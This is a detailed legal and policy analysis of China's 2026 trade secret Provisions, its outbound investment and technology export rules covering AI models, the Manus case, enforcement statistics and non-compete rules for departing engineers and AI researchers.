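The outbound investment rules apply to Chinese companies and residents who acquire businesses or assets abroad. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) describes them as the first State Council regulation devoted to such investment. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* (2026) says they leave the existing system of approvals and filings unchanged. Article 13 contains the main limits on technology. As translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, it bars investors from transferring technology, services or related data whose export China prohibits, and requires authorisation for restricted items. It also covers sending technical staff abroad,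 organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training overseas, so a company cannot avoid the limits by having its engineers teach a method in person instead of exporting files.

This is the training ban that the Free Malaysia Today subheading mentioned alongside the trade secret rules. The Provisions mention training only as a way to teach people to protect secrets. The ban is also narrower than the subheading suggests. It covers only technology already subject to export limits, so a Chinese carmaker can still train workers at a foreign factory in other methods. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* correctly attributes the limits on sending staff abroad to the investment rules.

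Under Article 15, the authorities review outbound investments that may affect national security, along with sales of the related assets. Article 17 forbids investors to infringe other people's trade secrets. According to the State Council's English text of the rules, an investor who breaks Article 17 and causes harm can lose the right to invest abroad for one to three years. The rules set no separate fine for breaching Article 13, so the authorities would have to punish an illegal technology transfer under other laws, such as those on exports.

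### The export catalogue and its draft revision

The catalogue determines which technologies an owner may not export, or may export only with a licence. MOFCOM and the science ministry maintain it under the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade. They have revised it several times since 2001, and one set of changes took effect on 15 July 2025, the day MOFCOM announced it.

The October 2026 draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The proposed bans cover the core technology of large AI models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The restricted list includes designs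 for certain advanced AI chips. A MOFCOM spokesperson said that "the vast majority" of AI technologies would remain freely exportable, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

The spokesperson also told Xinhua that how the draft would apply to AI companies abroad depends mainly on whether restricted technology leaves China. Letting foreign customers use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software query the model) would not count as exporting it, but installing the model locally overseas would. Companies could get automatic licences for open-source releases and for lower-risk cases, such as installing a model on their own cloud servers abroad.

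Under the Provisions, a lab may publish its model weights at any time, but doing so ends their trade secret protection. The draft catalogue would require the lab to get a licence before publishing a restricted model, even if the licence were automatic. The catalogue would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

The catalogue is not yet final, but since 16 October anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies has had to register first under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). This applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and any deal that puts its Chinese owner under foreign control. It also applies to exports that had begun but were not complete on that date. Exporters must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

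By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to an account affiliated with state media cited in ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a new market to the company. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the new controls as proposed.

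### Manus and the travel limits

In the Manus case, the government blocked a sale that the company's owners had agreed to. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in June 2025, and Meta acquired it that December for US$2 billion. On 27 April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, ordered the parties to unwind the deal. The NDRC used a foreign investment security review rather than export controls or antitrust law, as Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026) points out.

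The NDRC based its order on foreign investment review measures that took effect in 2021. Kenneth Zhou of the Beijing law firm JunHe considers it probably the first publicly reported ban under those measures on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector (in *The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). The order was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order gave no explanation and referred to the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity, as if to show that moving the company to Singapore made no difference.

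The Provisions would not have helped the NDRC block Manus's sale to Meta even if they had been in force. Nobody had accused Meta of stealing Manus's trade secrets, and a regulator cannot use an owner's rights to stop the owner from selling.

The government has also restricted people's travel. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reported in April that Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, had been unable to leave China since March 2026. On 26 May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026).

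A published rule on leaving the country followed in July. Article 4 of Decree No. 841 lets MOFCOM and other authorities stop a Chinese citizen from going abroad after a violation of export control or technology trade rules, if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) describes the decree and the outbound investment rules as an express legal basis for travel limits in technology export cases. But Article 4 does not fit well with the approvals that Bloomberg described, which apparently applied to people who had not violated anything.

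### Cross-border work, national interests and state secrets

Some articles of the Provisions concern foreign countries or the interests of the state. Article 9 lists confidentiality measures for cross-border collaboration, but they are optional and are meant for companies that keep working with people abroad. For example, a German manufacturer that shares drawings with engineers in Suzhou can use its access logs to support a complaint if one of the engineers leaks the drawings.

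Article 26 could have more effect on technology outflow. It treats an infringement as serious if it endangers national or public interests, which puts the fine in the higher range. The Provisions do not define national interests, so a regulator might decide that selling a stolen chip design to a foreign competitor endangers them, while selling it to a domestic one does not. The foreign sale would then carry a fine of at least RMB 1 million. But the regulator has to find an infringement first, so Article 26 gives it no power over a licence the owner has granted.

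Since March 2021, Article 219-1 of China's Criminal Law has made it a separate crime to steal, buy or illegally provide trade secrets for organisations or people outside China. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. Article 27 of the Provisions requires regulators to pass on suspected crimes, so the police or the state security authorities, rather than the market regulator, may handle a serious leak to a foreign company.

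Under Article 28, the State Secrets Law governs commercial information that is also a state secret. That law prohibits anyone, including the information's owner, from taking or sending state secrets out of the country without official approval. A company that develops guidance software for the military could therefore be unable to license it abroad, even if it owns all the code. The State Secrets Law would impose this restriction even without Article 28. The delivery company's prediction method is unlikely to be a state secret.

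### Theft that happens abroad

Article 29 applies to trade secret infringement committed outside China if it disrupts competition in the Chinese market and harms the lawful rights of businesses in China. Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* (2026) puts "or" between the two effects, which would make Article 29 much broader. The Chinese text lists them one after the other without "or", and the natural reading is that a case must involve both.

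The difference matters for technology outflow. Suppose the engineer moves to Singapore and gives the prediction method to a company there. If that company uses it in an app that competes for customers in Shanghai, that probably meets both conditions. If it uses the method only in Indonesia, the delivery company may lose a licence fee or a future export market, but competition inside China barely changes. Article 29 probably does not cover this second case, even though a foreign company has gained Chinese technology and taken it to other markets.

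A regulator may not need Article 29 if part of the infringement happened in China. For example, an engineer who uploads the code from an office in Shanghai to a server in Singapore has infringed the secret in Shanghai, so Article 10 applies.

Article 29 also adds no new penalties. It refers regulators to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which has covered conduct abroad since the 2025 amendment took effect, and to other relevant laws.

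Neither the article nor the rest of the Provisions explains how to collect a fine from a company overseas. Chinese inspectors cannot search an office in Singapore on their own authority, and courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments. In practice, the regulator would need something within reach in China:

- **Money and property.** If the company does not pay, the regulator can ask a Chinese court to enforce the fine against its bank accounts in China, its shares in a Chinese subsidiary or money that Chinese customers owe it. The subsidiary's own assets are harder to reach, because it is a separate company, unless it took part in the infringement.
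- **Business in China.** The regulator can order the company to stop using the secret. A company that earns much of its income in China has a strong reason to comply, even if the fine is small.
- **People.** An engineer who moved abroad may still have savings in China, or may return.

If the Singapore company owes a fine of RMB 3 million and its only asset in China is RMB 2 million owed to it on an unpaid bill, the court might recover only that RMB 2 million. A company with no assets, customers or staff in China could largely ignore the decision.

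Evidence is also hard to get. Inspectors cannot copy files from the company's servers in Singapore, so they would have to compare its product with the delivery company's, or find messages and files on devices in China. The delivery company may do better to sue in Singapore, where a court can order the company to hand over documents and pay damages.

### A coordinated policy or a coincidence

The first argument that these measures were coordinated is their timing. In the five weeks from 27 April to 1 June 2026, the NDRC blocked the Manus deal, Bloomberg reported the travel limits, the State Council released its investment rules and the Provisions took effect. Caixin Global's *The Geopolitics of Capital and China’s Outbound Investment Overhaul* (2026) also groups the investment rules with other regulations from the first half of the year, on subjects such as supply-chain security.

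But SAMR had set the 1 June date on 24 February, two months before the Manus order. The State Council approved the investment rules only on 17 April, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). If anyone matched the two dates, it was probably the State Council. Premier Li Qiang signed the rules on 5 May and the government released them almost four weeks later, so the timing could have been deliberate. However, the officials who explained the rules in Xinhua's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026) did not connect them with the Provisions.

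The two texts also have separate drafting histories. SAMR published its first draft of the Provisions in September 2020 and finalised them after the legislature amended the underlying statute. The Ministry of Justice, the NDRC and MOFCOM drafted the investment rules, which were part of the State Council's legislative plans for 2025 and 2026. The Ministry of Justice consulted more than 100 organisations in three rounds. Geopolitechs reports speculation that the Manus case added momentum, but finds no mention of it in the rules or the official explanations. The order in that case came ten days after the State Council approved the rules, although officials were already examining the deal at the time of the approval.

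Article 1 of the Provisions refers only to trade secrets and fair competition, while Article 1 of the investment rules refers to national sovereignty, security and development interests. The officials also spoke of geopolitical risk and fiercer international competition when discussing the investment rules. In Global Times, Chinese analysts and industry experts described the export catalogue as a way to prevent the outflow of core technologies, though MOFCOM said the draft was routine and did not target any country. Since the government states its security aims openly elsewhere, their absence from Article 1 of the Provisions is some evidence that SAMR had a different main purpose. This evidence is not conclusive, because Article 26 refers to national interests.

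The choice of industries is better evidence of a common policy. SAMR's June service month focused on biomedicine, semiconductors and AI. The October draft covers biomedicine and AI, and its AI list includes chip design. Both sets of officials are evidently following the same industrial priorities. The overlap does not prove that they planned the measures together, because companies in these industries also spend heavily on research and have valuable secrets to lose.

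Most likely, SAMR wrote the Provisions mainly to modernise trade secret enforcement, and they became useful to a government that was also tightening control over technology exports. Bloomberg's account of that wider policy is sound, but the government's power to stop an owner who wants to transfer technology abroad comes from the export, investment and state secrets rules, not from the Provisions.

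The Provisions can still reduce the outflow of technology that is not on the export catalogue if its owner objects. The delivery company's method is probably too ordinary to be listed, so export controls would not stop an engineer from taking it to Singapore. A complaint under the Provisions might prevent the transfer if the company notices the download before the engineer leaves.

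## How often regulators act, and what foreign companies gain and risk

Market regulators across China handled 383 trade secret cases from the start of 2024 to 18 August 2026, or about 12 a month, according to Yao Lei of SAMR. The Provisions were in force for only the last eleven weeks of that period, so the total can't be used to judge their effect.

Cases appear to have been increasing already, based on an earlier SAMR figure. National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases 5 Typical Cases* (2025) translates a release of 31 December 2024 that reported 120 trade secret cases among 11,036 unfair competition cases "since 2024", a share of 1.1%. China Briefing treats both numbers as totals for 2024, which would mean an average of 10 trade secret cases a month that year and more than 13 a month afterwards.

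But 11,036 probably covers only part of 2024, because MLex's *China's SAMR investigates 14,200 unfair-competition cases in 2024, fines $113m* gives a higher figure for the full year. If trade secrets made up the same share of the missing cases, there would have been about 154 trade secret cases in 2024, or 13 a month, and the rate since then would be slightly under 12 a month. The apparent increase would then disappear, though the numbers are too rough to show a decrease.

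SAMR reported 14,679 unfair competition cases and RMB 615 million in fines and confiscations for 2025, according to *《中国反不正当竞争执法年度报告（2025）》发布* (2026) in Legal Daily (法治日报). At 12 a month, trade secret cases would again be about 1% of the total. Regulators handle far more cases involving other kinds of intellectual property. Xinhua's *China ups efforts to combat IP violations in 2024* (2025) reported 44,000 trademark, patent and similar cases for 2024. China also has about 200 local trade secret protection service points for every trade secret case regulators handle in a year.

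Shanghai's regulators handled 58 cases in three years and closed 22 of them in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *In the past three years, the supervisory department in Shanghai has handled* (2026), which reported on a white paper of 11 March. They had opened another 15 cases in 2026 by late August, 法治日报 reported. That is roughly the 2025 pace, so Shanghai had seen no obvious surge after the Provisions took effect.

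Even these figures are hard to reconcile. The white paper gives total fines of RMB 1.67 million for the 22 cases closed in 2025. Yet SAMR reports that a Shanghai district imposed fines of RMB 1.7 million in a single case that September. The city may count a case as closed only after the offender has paid or run out of appeals.

### Criminal and civil cases

Prosecutors receive trade secret cases about as often as regulators handle them. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPP calls for synergy in trade secret protection to safeguard genuine innovation* (2026) gives a total of 488 cases involving 1,242 people from 2023 to June 2026, or nearly 12 cases a month. The police had sent these cases to prosecutors for possible charges, so some will have ended without a conviction.

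Regulators and prosecutors have similar numbers of cases, even though a regulator can act on any infringement, while a prosecution normally requires a loss or gain of at least RMB 300,000. This suggests that owners with smaller losses rarely complain to anyone.

Owners can also recover money through a prosecution. In 47 criminal cases over the same period, they brought a civil claim alongside the charges. One owner in Hunan received more than RMB 18 million in compensation and punitive damages.

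The number of civil suits is less clear. Cao (2025) reported in *Courts vow to work harder to curb monopolistic behavior* that courts concluded about 10,000 unfair competition suits in 2024, but that total includes trade secret suits without counting them separately. The Supreme People's Court's own cases are a poor substitute for a national count because in 2023 the Court stopped accepting new trade secret cases unless they were major, according to China IPR's *Analyzing Trade Secret Protections* (2026). Zhao's (2026) *Trade Secret Adjudication Trends of the Supreme People's Court IP Tribunal (2025)*, which China IPR discusses, covers only judgments that the Court has made public.

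China IPR adds that civil trade secret suits have also been rare in China, so a preference for suing does not fully explain why owners avoid regulators.

### Why so few owners complain

An owner who complains to a regulator cannot get damages, but some owners have been paid through settlements. In the Shanghai case, two former researchers had set up companies to make a component for gas chromatographs, instruments that separate chemical mixtures. The district regulator held ten rounds of talks, and the parties agreed on compensation and on who owned the related patents. In Liyang, a city in Jiangsu, a businessman who had bought a machinery maker's drawings paid the company RMB 3.8 million. In an earlier case in Guangzhou, a sales agent that had made RMB 21.8 million from stolen customer data returned RMB 19 million.

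Offenders have a reason to settle, because regulators reduce fines for those who repair the harm. The Liyang businessman received a fine of RMB 100,000, the normal minimum. Three other people in the cases that SAMR published in August 2026 received fines of RMB 30,000 to 50,000 after compensating the owner or reaching a settlement. In Shanghai, the average fine over three years was about RMB 86,000 per case. An owner can therefore negotiate while the regulator is deciding on the penalty, but has to sue if the offender refuses to pay.

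Proving a violation is the harder problem. In March 2022 Hangzhou's regulator opened a case against a former employee of a company that makes nano-alloy powder, a material used in chip production. The employee had founded a competitor. An appraisal found that some of the two companies' technical information was the same, but the competitor argued that the technology was common knowledge and submitted expired foreign patents as evidence. The experts could not agree whether the technology was secret.

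The regulator then advised the owner to sue, because a civil court could shift the burden of proof to the accused. The courts obtained the inspectors' evidence, and the owner won at both levels. The regulator fined the former employee and the competitor RMB 300,000 each on 28 March 2025, three years after opening the case.

The Provisions would probably not have made this case much easier. Article 20 lets a regulator infer infringement from similarity and access, but the experts disagreed about whether the information was secret. An owner in the same position today might still have to go to court for a ruling on secrecy.

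Simpler cases can move faster. In Zibo, a city in Shandong, an engineer emailed an employer's drawings to a private mailbox and applied in a child's name for a patent on the technology. The employer complained around December 2024, and the regulator fined the engineer in July 2025. The regulator also worked with the national patent office so that the employer could still get a patent, even though the engineer's application had made the technology public.

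A company deciding whether to file a complaint has few statistics to guide it. SAMR's total of 383 does not show how many complaints regulators rejected, how long cases took or how often foreign owners succeeded. China IPR has long criticized the lack of data, and it also finds signs that transparency declined during the trade war with the United States.

Some owners also go to the police instead of regulators because their losses are large enough for a criminal case. But regulators handle large cases too. The Guangzhou agent's profit was more than 70 times the normal criminal threshold, and SAMR's account mentions a fine of RMB 4 million but no prosecution.

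Yao said in August that SAMR would draw up a policy document on trade secret protection and set fixed procedures for passing cases between regulators and the police. SAMR also wants to make it easier to use evidence from administrative cases in criminal ones, and vice versa. Prosecutors said they would send regulators any cases they drop that still deserve an administrative penalty. These steps could raise the number of administrative cases even if owners don't file more complaints.

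### The June 2026 service month

SAMR's campaign in June 2026 was much larger than its caseload, but most of the activity was outreach. Beijing News' *商业秘密保护加码 查处383件侵权案* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown:

| Activity | Number | Companies taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity events | 4,950 | About 45,000 |
| Training sessions | 1,514 | About 27,000 |
| Discussion and guidance meetings | 2,196 | About 16,000 |
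| Company requests and difficulties resolved | 1,319 | Not stated |
| Exchanges between regions | 159 | Not stated |
| Example cases published | 272 | Not stated |

The attendance figures may count the same company more than once, since a firm could go to a training session and a meeting.

None of these figures is a count of new investigations. The 272 example cases come closest, but local regulators published them to warn and educate. That number also equals about 70% of all the trade secret cases regulators had handled since the start of 2024, so many of the examples must have been old.

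SAMR does not say what companies asked for in the 1,319 requests, and many may only have wanted advice on confidentiality agreements. But if one in ten had led to a case, a single month would have produced almost a normal year's caseload. A large rise in cases in the second half of 2026 would suggest that the outreach had persuaded companies to complain.

Beijing News lists a faster complaint channel for the campaign's priority industries among the enforcement measures. The campaign also encouraged export-oriented regions to set up platforms that warn companies about leaks abroad and help them respond.

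### Cases about AI, code and data

SAMR published six example cases in August 2026. All of them predate the Provisions, and the regulators decided them under the 2019 version of the statute.

| Regulator | What the offender took | Date of decision | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liyang, Jiangsu | Drawings for heavy machinery | 6 January 2025 | RMB 100,000 and RMB 50,000 |
| Hangzhou, Zhejiang | Process for making nano-alloy powder | 28 March 2025 | RMB 300,000 each for two parties |
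| Zibo, Shandong | Equipment drawings | 9 July 2025 | RMB 30,000 |
| Yangpu, Shanghai | Design of a gas chromatograph component | 15 September 2025 | RMB 1.7 million across four parties |
| Liangjiang, Chongqing | Script for a short online drama | 12 March 2026 | RMB 50,000 |
| Hangzhou, Zhejiang | Prompts and rules for an AI model | 28 May 2026 | RMB 350,000 |

Hangzhou's regulator decided the AI case four days before the Provisions took effect. Sun, a senior algorithm expert, had led development of an employer's model for reviewing material in one specialised field. While still in that job, Sun used a spouse's identity to set up a company called Fayuan. In June 2024 Sun sent Fayuan's developers the employer's prompt templates, review rules and labelling standards, which they used to build a similar model. Sun left the job in July 2025. The regulator is dealing with Fayuan separately.

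SAMR calls this China's first case about trade secrets in a large AI model built for a particular field. It praised the decision for moving beyond a fixation on code, since the stolen material was mostly written in ordinary language. The decision helps owners of prompts, which Article 5 does not mention.

Experts in the case assessed the prompts, review rules and labelling standards together and found that the combination was secret, valuable and protected. China IP Law Update's *China's SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* reads the case as establishing that each of these can be a trade secret, but the finding covers only the combination. A developer who loses one prompt would still have to show that it qualifies by itself. The case also concerned an insider with a confidentiality agreement, so it does not settle what happens when a customer gets a model to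 reveal its prompt.

Regulators punished digital theft before the 2026 rules. SAMR's examples from December 2024 include a Hangzhou engineer who downloaded video-encoding code after leaving an employer and was fined RMB 300,000. The Guangzhou agent used a program to copy customer and order records from its supplier's internal system. A salesperson in Shanghai worked out former colleagues' passwords and downloaded customer reports. In all of these cases, regulators relied on the statute without needing the new list in Article 5.

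The first penalties under the Provisions may take time to appear. A complaint from June 2026 could easily take seven months, as the one in Zibo did, or much longer if the technology is complex. The older statute will also remain relevant for a while. The Chongqing and Hangzhou decisions of 2026 both applied the 2019 text because the offenders had acted in 2024, before the amended law took effect in October 2025.

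### What foreign companies gain

SAMR's Provisions give foreign owners the same rights as Chinese ones. Article 8 also covers licensees, so a German manufacturer that licenses a process to its subsidiary in Suzhou can let the subsidiary file a complaint in its own name.

For many foreign companies, the most useful result of a complaint to the regulator may be the evidence that inspectors collect. Chinese civil procedure has no general equivalent of American discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, so an owner often cannot see a competitor's files, but inspectors can copy them. The nano-alloy case shows how this evidence can help in a later lawsuit, though in that case the courts obtained it from the regulator. A foreign owner will therefore probably have to ask the court for the regulator's file instead of receiving it directly.

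A stop order is also worth more to some foreign companies than damages. If a former supplier in Suzhou is using a foreign manufacturer's process to undercut it, ending that use protects the manufacturer's future sales in China.

There is less evidence about how regulators treat foreign owners in practice. Yao cited cases in Shanghai and Jiangsu, but press reports of those remarks give no names, numbers or outcomes. Two of SAMR's six August examples come from Shanghai and Jiangsu, but SAMR does not identify either owner as foreign or say whether Yao meant these cases. It partly conceals owners' names, so some of them could be foreign-invested companies.

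The cases Yao mentioned show that regulators have acted for foreign companies at least a few times. To judge whether they act as readily for foreign companies as for Chinese ones, one would need to know how many foreign owners complained and how many of those complaints led to a penalty.

### What foreign companies risk

A foreign company can also be the target of a complaint and be inspected without a judicial warrant. With about 12 cases a month nationwide, any one company is unlikely to be penalized. However, SAMR's count may leave out inspections that found nothing, which are the concern if a rival complains in order to disrupt a company's business.

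Hiring is probably the most common source of trouble. China Briefing warns that foreign-invested companies can face scrutiny after recruiting from competitors, and former employees appear in most of SAMR's examples.

Officials may see a company's secrets whether it is the complainant or the accused. A complainant can keep its first submission fairly general, but an expert who compares its process with a competitor's will need the technical details.

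Article 21 requires officials to keep both sides' secrets confidential. SAMR's published examples describe the stolen technology only in general terms, which suggests that regulators take some care. But the Provisions set no penalty for a leak. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law provides for disciplinary action against officials, which does not compensate the company. The company may also find it difficult to prove who leaked the information.

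Article 21 also does not mention outside experts, although regulators rely on them in technical cases. Hangzhou's regulator asked experts to review the nano-alloy technology several times. A company can reduce the risk of a leak by requiring each expert to sign a confidentiality agreement, which creates a duty under Article 12.

Article 17 bans false complaints, but the ban gives only partial protection. The Provisions set no specific penalty for breaking it, and it does not stop a rival who sincerely believes in a weak case. The requirement that regulators have preliminary evidence before opening a case is a better safeguard in practice.

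SAMR also removed a risk for foreign companies when it dropped a draft rule that would have let owners complain in their own city, where officials might favour a local employer. A Chinese company that accuses a foreign rival in Shanghai of theft normally has to persuade Shanghai's regulators. But this works against foreign owners when they are the victims, because they may have to complain in a city where the infringer is an important employer.

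## Employees who change jobs or report wrongdoing

Trade secret disputes often begin with someone who had permission to see the secret. In a study of Chinese cases, the law firm Dacheng (2022) named employees who change jobs or start rival companies as one of the main causes. Unlike an outside thief, an engineer already knows which files are valuable, has daily access to them, and understands them well enough to rebuild the product elsewhere.

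An engineer who changes jobs takes years of experience along, even without copying a file. The law has to separate the old employer's secrets from the engineer's general professional skills.

### What a departing employee owes

Telling departing employees to return or delete secret material is one of the optional confidentiality measures in Article 9. If the employer never asks, the article does not oblige the employee to return anything. The Sun Daily reports instead that the rules say departing employees "must" destroy any trade secrets they hold.

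The Article 12 duty to keep a secret continues after the job ends, with no time limit. An engineer who left five years ago must still keep the old employer's method confidential if it remains secret.

Copies left on a former employee's devices can cause trouble for both sides. Suppose an engineer worked from home and kept code on a private laptop with the employer's permission. Article 10 forbids unauthorised downloads after permission has expired, but this download was lawful, and it is less clear whether keeping the copy breaks the rule. A written request from the employer to delete it removes most of the doubt. China Briefing recommends that employers keep a record of returned material, which can also help the engineer if the employer later makes an accusation.

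For salespeople, the dispute is usually about customers. The Supreme People's Court's 2020 interpretation covers customers who dealt with a company because they personally trusted one employee. If the employee can prove that such a customer freely chose to follow them to a new firm, the court must find that the employee did not obtain the secret improperly. SAMR's 2025 draft had the same rule, but the final text does not. Courts still apply the rule, and regulators would have good reason to do the same.

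### General skill and remembered secrets

Article 15 generally lets former employees use the general knowledge, skills and industry experience they gained at work, along with industry information from public sources. SAMR's 2020 draft had a narrower exemption, in an article on secrets that a person may use only for limited purposes. That article excluded employees' "own" (自身) knowledge, experience and skills from those secrets. The 2025 draft had no such exemption. The final text protects "general" (通用) knowledge instead, which could matter to a specialist, because the skills someone develops over five years of tuning one company's chip are their own but may not be general.

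Part of the exemption is redundant, because information that people in the field generally know and can easily obtain already fails the secrecy test. The exemption is more useful for unwritten judgement, such as a sense of when a training run is about to go wrong.

The line is especially hard to draw for AI researchers. Suppose a researcher spends a year testing ways to train a large model, and three of them fail. The researcher then moves to another lab and, unlike the engineer who uploaded the model's weights, takes no files. In the researcher's second week there, a new colleague proposes one of the failed methods.

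If the researcher replies that the old lab tried it and that it broke down above a certain model size, the reply probably discloses a secret. That information might save the new lab weeks of computing, which would give the information commercial value. If the researcher instead points to a published paper that describes the same weakness, there is no secret to disclose.

The rules are hard to apply to a researcher who remembers a result from an old lab and, without mentioning it, steers a new team towards something else. Under Article 11 of the Provisions, "use" includes adjusting business activities on the basis of a secret, so a strict regulator could call this an infringement. But the researcher cannot forget the result, and that reading would make it almost impossible for them to work in the same field again. A better test is how specific the remembered result is, and whether a competent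 researcher could have reached the same view from public work.

| What the researcher remembers | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| How to notice early that a training run is unstable | General skill |
| A published method's weakness, which several papers describe | Public information |
| The point at which an unpublished method failed, and why | Probably a secret, but its use is hard to prove |
| The exact proportions of the old lab's training data | A secret, if the lab protected them |

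A person who takes a secret only in memory can still break the rules. Under the 2020 draft, people who had access to a secret could not reconstruct it from memory and call this reverse engineering. SAMR dropped that provision, but Article 12 covers any secret a person holds, whether or not it is in a document.

Proof is a bigger obstacle for the old employer. The inference in Article 20 requires matching information on both sides, and an experiment that the new lab never ran produces no information to compare. The old employer might point to the new lab's speed, as the plaintiff did in the fingertip-recognition case. The new lab can protect itself by recording why it rejected each method and which public work it relied on.

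### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars a former employee from joining or starting a competing business for a fixed period, so the old employer does not have to prove that anyone used a secret. But it also keeps a researcher who would never have revealed anything from taking a job with a competitor.

China's Labour Contract Law allows non-compete agreements with senior managers, senior technical staff and others who have a duty of confidentiality, for up to two years after they leave. On 4 September 2025 the labour ministry issued advisory guidelines for companies. Under these, people who have only general professional skills and ordinary business information do not have such a duty. The ministry also advises employers to name the competitors covered where possible, and not normally to extend the restriction to the whole country without a good reason.

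The guidelines also recommend that monthly compensation should generally be at least 30% of the employee's average monthly pay over the previous 12 months, or 50% if the restriction lasts more than a year. The penalty for a breach should not normally exceed five times the total compensation. A researcher who earned RMB 100,000 a month and accepted a two-year restriction would therefore receive at least RMB 50,000 a month, or RMB 1.2 million in all. At that rate, the penalty for joining a rival would normally be at most RMB 6 million. If the employer falls more than three months behind with the payments, the researcher may stop complying with the restriction.

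Many employers have used non-competes on people who knew no trade secrets. *Top court interpretation curbs misuse of non-compete clause* (Cao, 2025) describes a Nanjing restaurant that sued a former cold-dish chef for RMB 100,000 after he went to work in two hotels. The chef said he had prepared basic dishes such as cucumbers and salads. The court found that he had no access to trade secrets and declared the agreement invalid. A Beijing court also rejected a technology company's claim for RMB 1.75 million against a livestreamer who specialised in traditional Chinese medicine.

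In a 2023 paper, Yu Shuhong, a law professor at Wuhan University, examined 454 court rulings on non-competes. More than 70% of the employees held lower-level jobs, including sales, teaching at training centres, security, cleaning and reception. This is good evidence that the agreements extend well beyond senior engineers. But the sample excludes people who complied or settled, and a junior salesperson may still know valuable customer information. The study also predates the current rules and did not measure whether non-competes slow job changes or innovation, so it provides little evidence of how they affect AI research.

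Beijing's No. 1 Intermediate People's Court concluded 432 non-compete cases from 2020 to June 2025, about twice as many as from 2014 to 2019, although the later period was six months shorter. These 432 cases still made up only 3.72% of its labour cases.

The Supreme People's Court responded with a new interpretation on labour disputes, in force since 1 September 2025. Article 13, translated by National Law Review, requires a court to declare a non-compete ineffective at the employee's request if the employee did not know or have access to the employer's trade secrets or confidential matters related to intellectual property. If the employee did have access, the scope, region and duration of the restriction should match what they knew, as *China’s Supreme People’s Court Limits Non-Competes to be Consistent with Employee Access* (China IP Law Update, 2025) explains.

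These changes can also benefit employers. Morgan Lewis' *Noncompetes in China* (2025) presents the recent developments as guidance for making non-compete agreements easier to enforce. This reading is fair for senior technical staff, since the interpretation also confirms that employees who break a valid non-compete are liable. An AI researcher usually has access to secrets, so will seldom avoid the agreement entirely, but can still object that it is too broad, for example if it bans someone who worked only on speech recognition from every AI job in China.

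### Two cases about recruiting a rival's staff

The Supreme People's Court included a criminal case about chips and a civil case about poaching in its typical intellectual property cases of 2025. China IP Law Update translates them in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Typical Intellectual Property Cases of People’s Courts* (2026).

The chip case concerned HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary that develops Wi-Fi chips. Zhang, who had run its radio-frequency chip department, left in February 2021 and founded the company Zunpai the next month, according to *Huawei chip theft case verdict now final* (Zhou, 2025). Four HiSilicon colleagues became executives at Zunpai, and the five decided to develop similar chips. They then recruited seven more employees with offers of good pay and prospects. Before and after leaving, these seven collected HiSilicon's technical information for Zunpai, sometimes with help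 from two people who still worked at HiSilicon. They took screenshots, copied material out and sent files over the messaging app WeChat.

When Zhang learned that HiSilicon was preparing to sue, he had others delete data from Zunpai's server and destroy its hard drives. Huanqiu's *侵犯华为芯片技术,估值超3亿!14人被判刑* (2025) reports that prosecutors identified more than 40 items of secret technical information and brought in telecommunications experts to help assess them. An appraiser put a reasonable licence fee for the technology at more than RMB 317 million, and the court used that figure as the loss.

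On 28 July 2025 the Shanghai Third Intermediate People's Court convicted all 14 defendants, none of whom appealed. Zhang received six years in prison, a fine of RMB 3 million and a five-year ban from the chip industry. The other four executives received three to five years. The remaining nine, including the two who had never left HiSilicon, received suspended sentences and fines of RMB 200,000 to RMB 1 million.

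The case does little to clarify how to distinguish an employee's own skills from the employer's trade secrets, because the employees plainly took information out of HiSilicon. A chip designer who left with only experience would have been much harder to prosecute.

The deciding issue in the Suzhou case was one company's hiring of a competitor's former employees. The two companies, which the published account calls Ke and Zhui, had settled an earlier trade secret dispute by agreeing not to hire certain people from each other. The ban covered current employees, anyone who had left in the previous six months and anyone under a non-compete. Zhui still recruited more than 20 former Ke employees, including department heads and senior technical executives. It had third parties sign the recruits' contracts and pay their wages to help them evade their non-competes, and it offered to cover what they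 would owe for breaking those agreements.

The first court dismissed Ke's claim. On appeal, the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court found unfair competition without requiring Ke to prove that anyone took a secret to Zhui. It ordered Zhui to stop and awarded Ke RMB 1 million, half what Ke had asked for.

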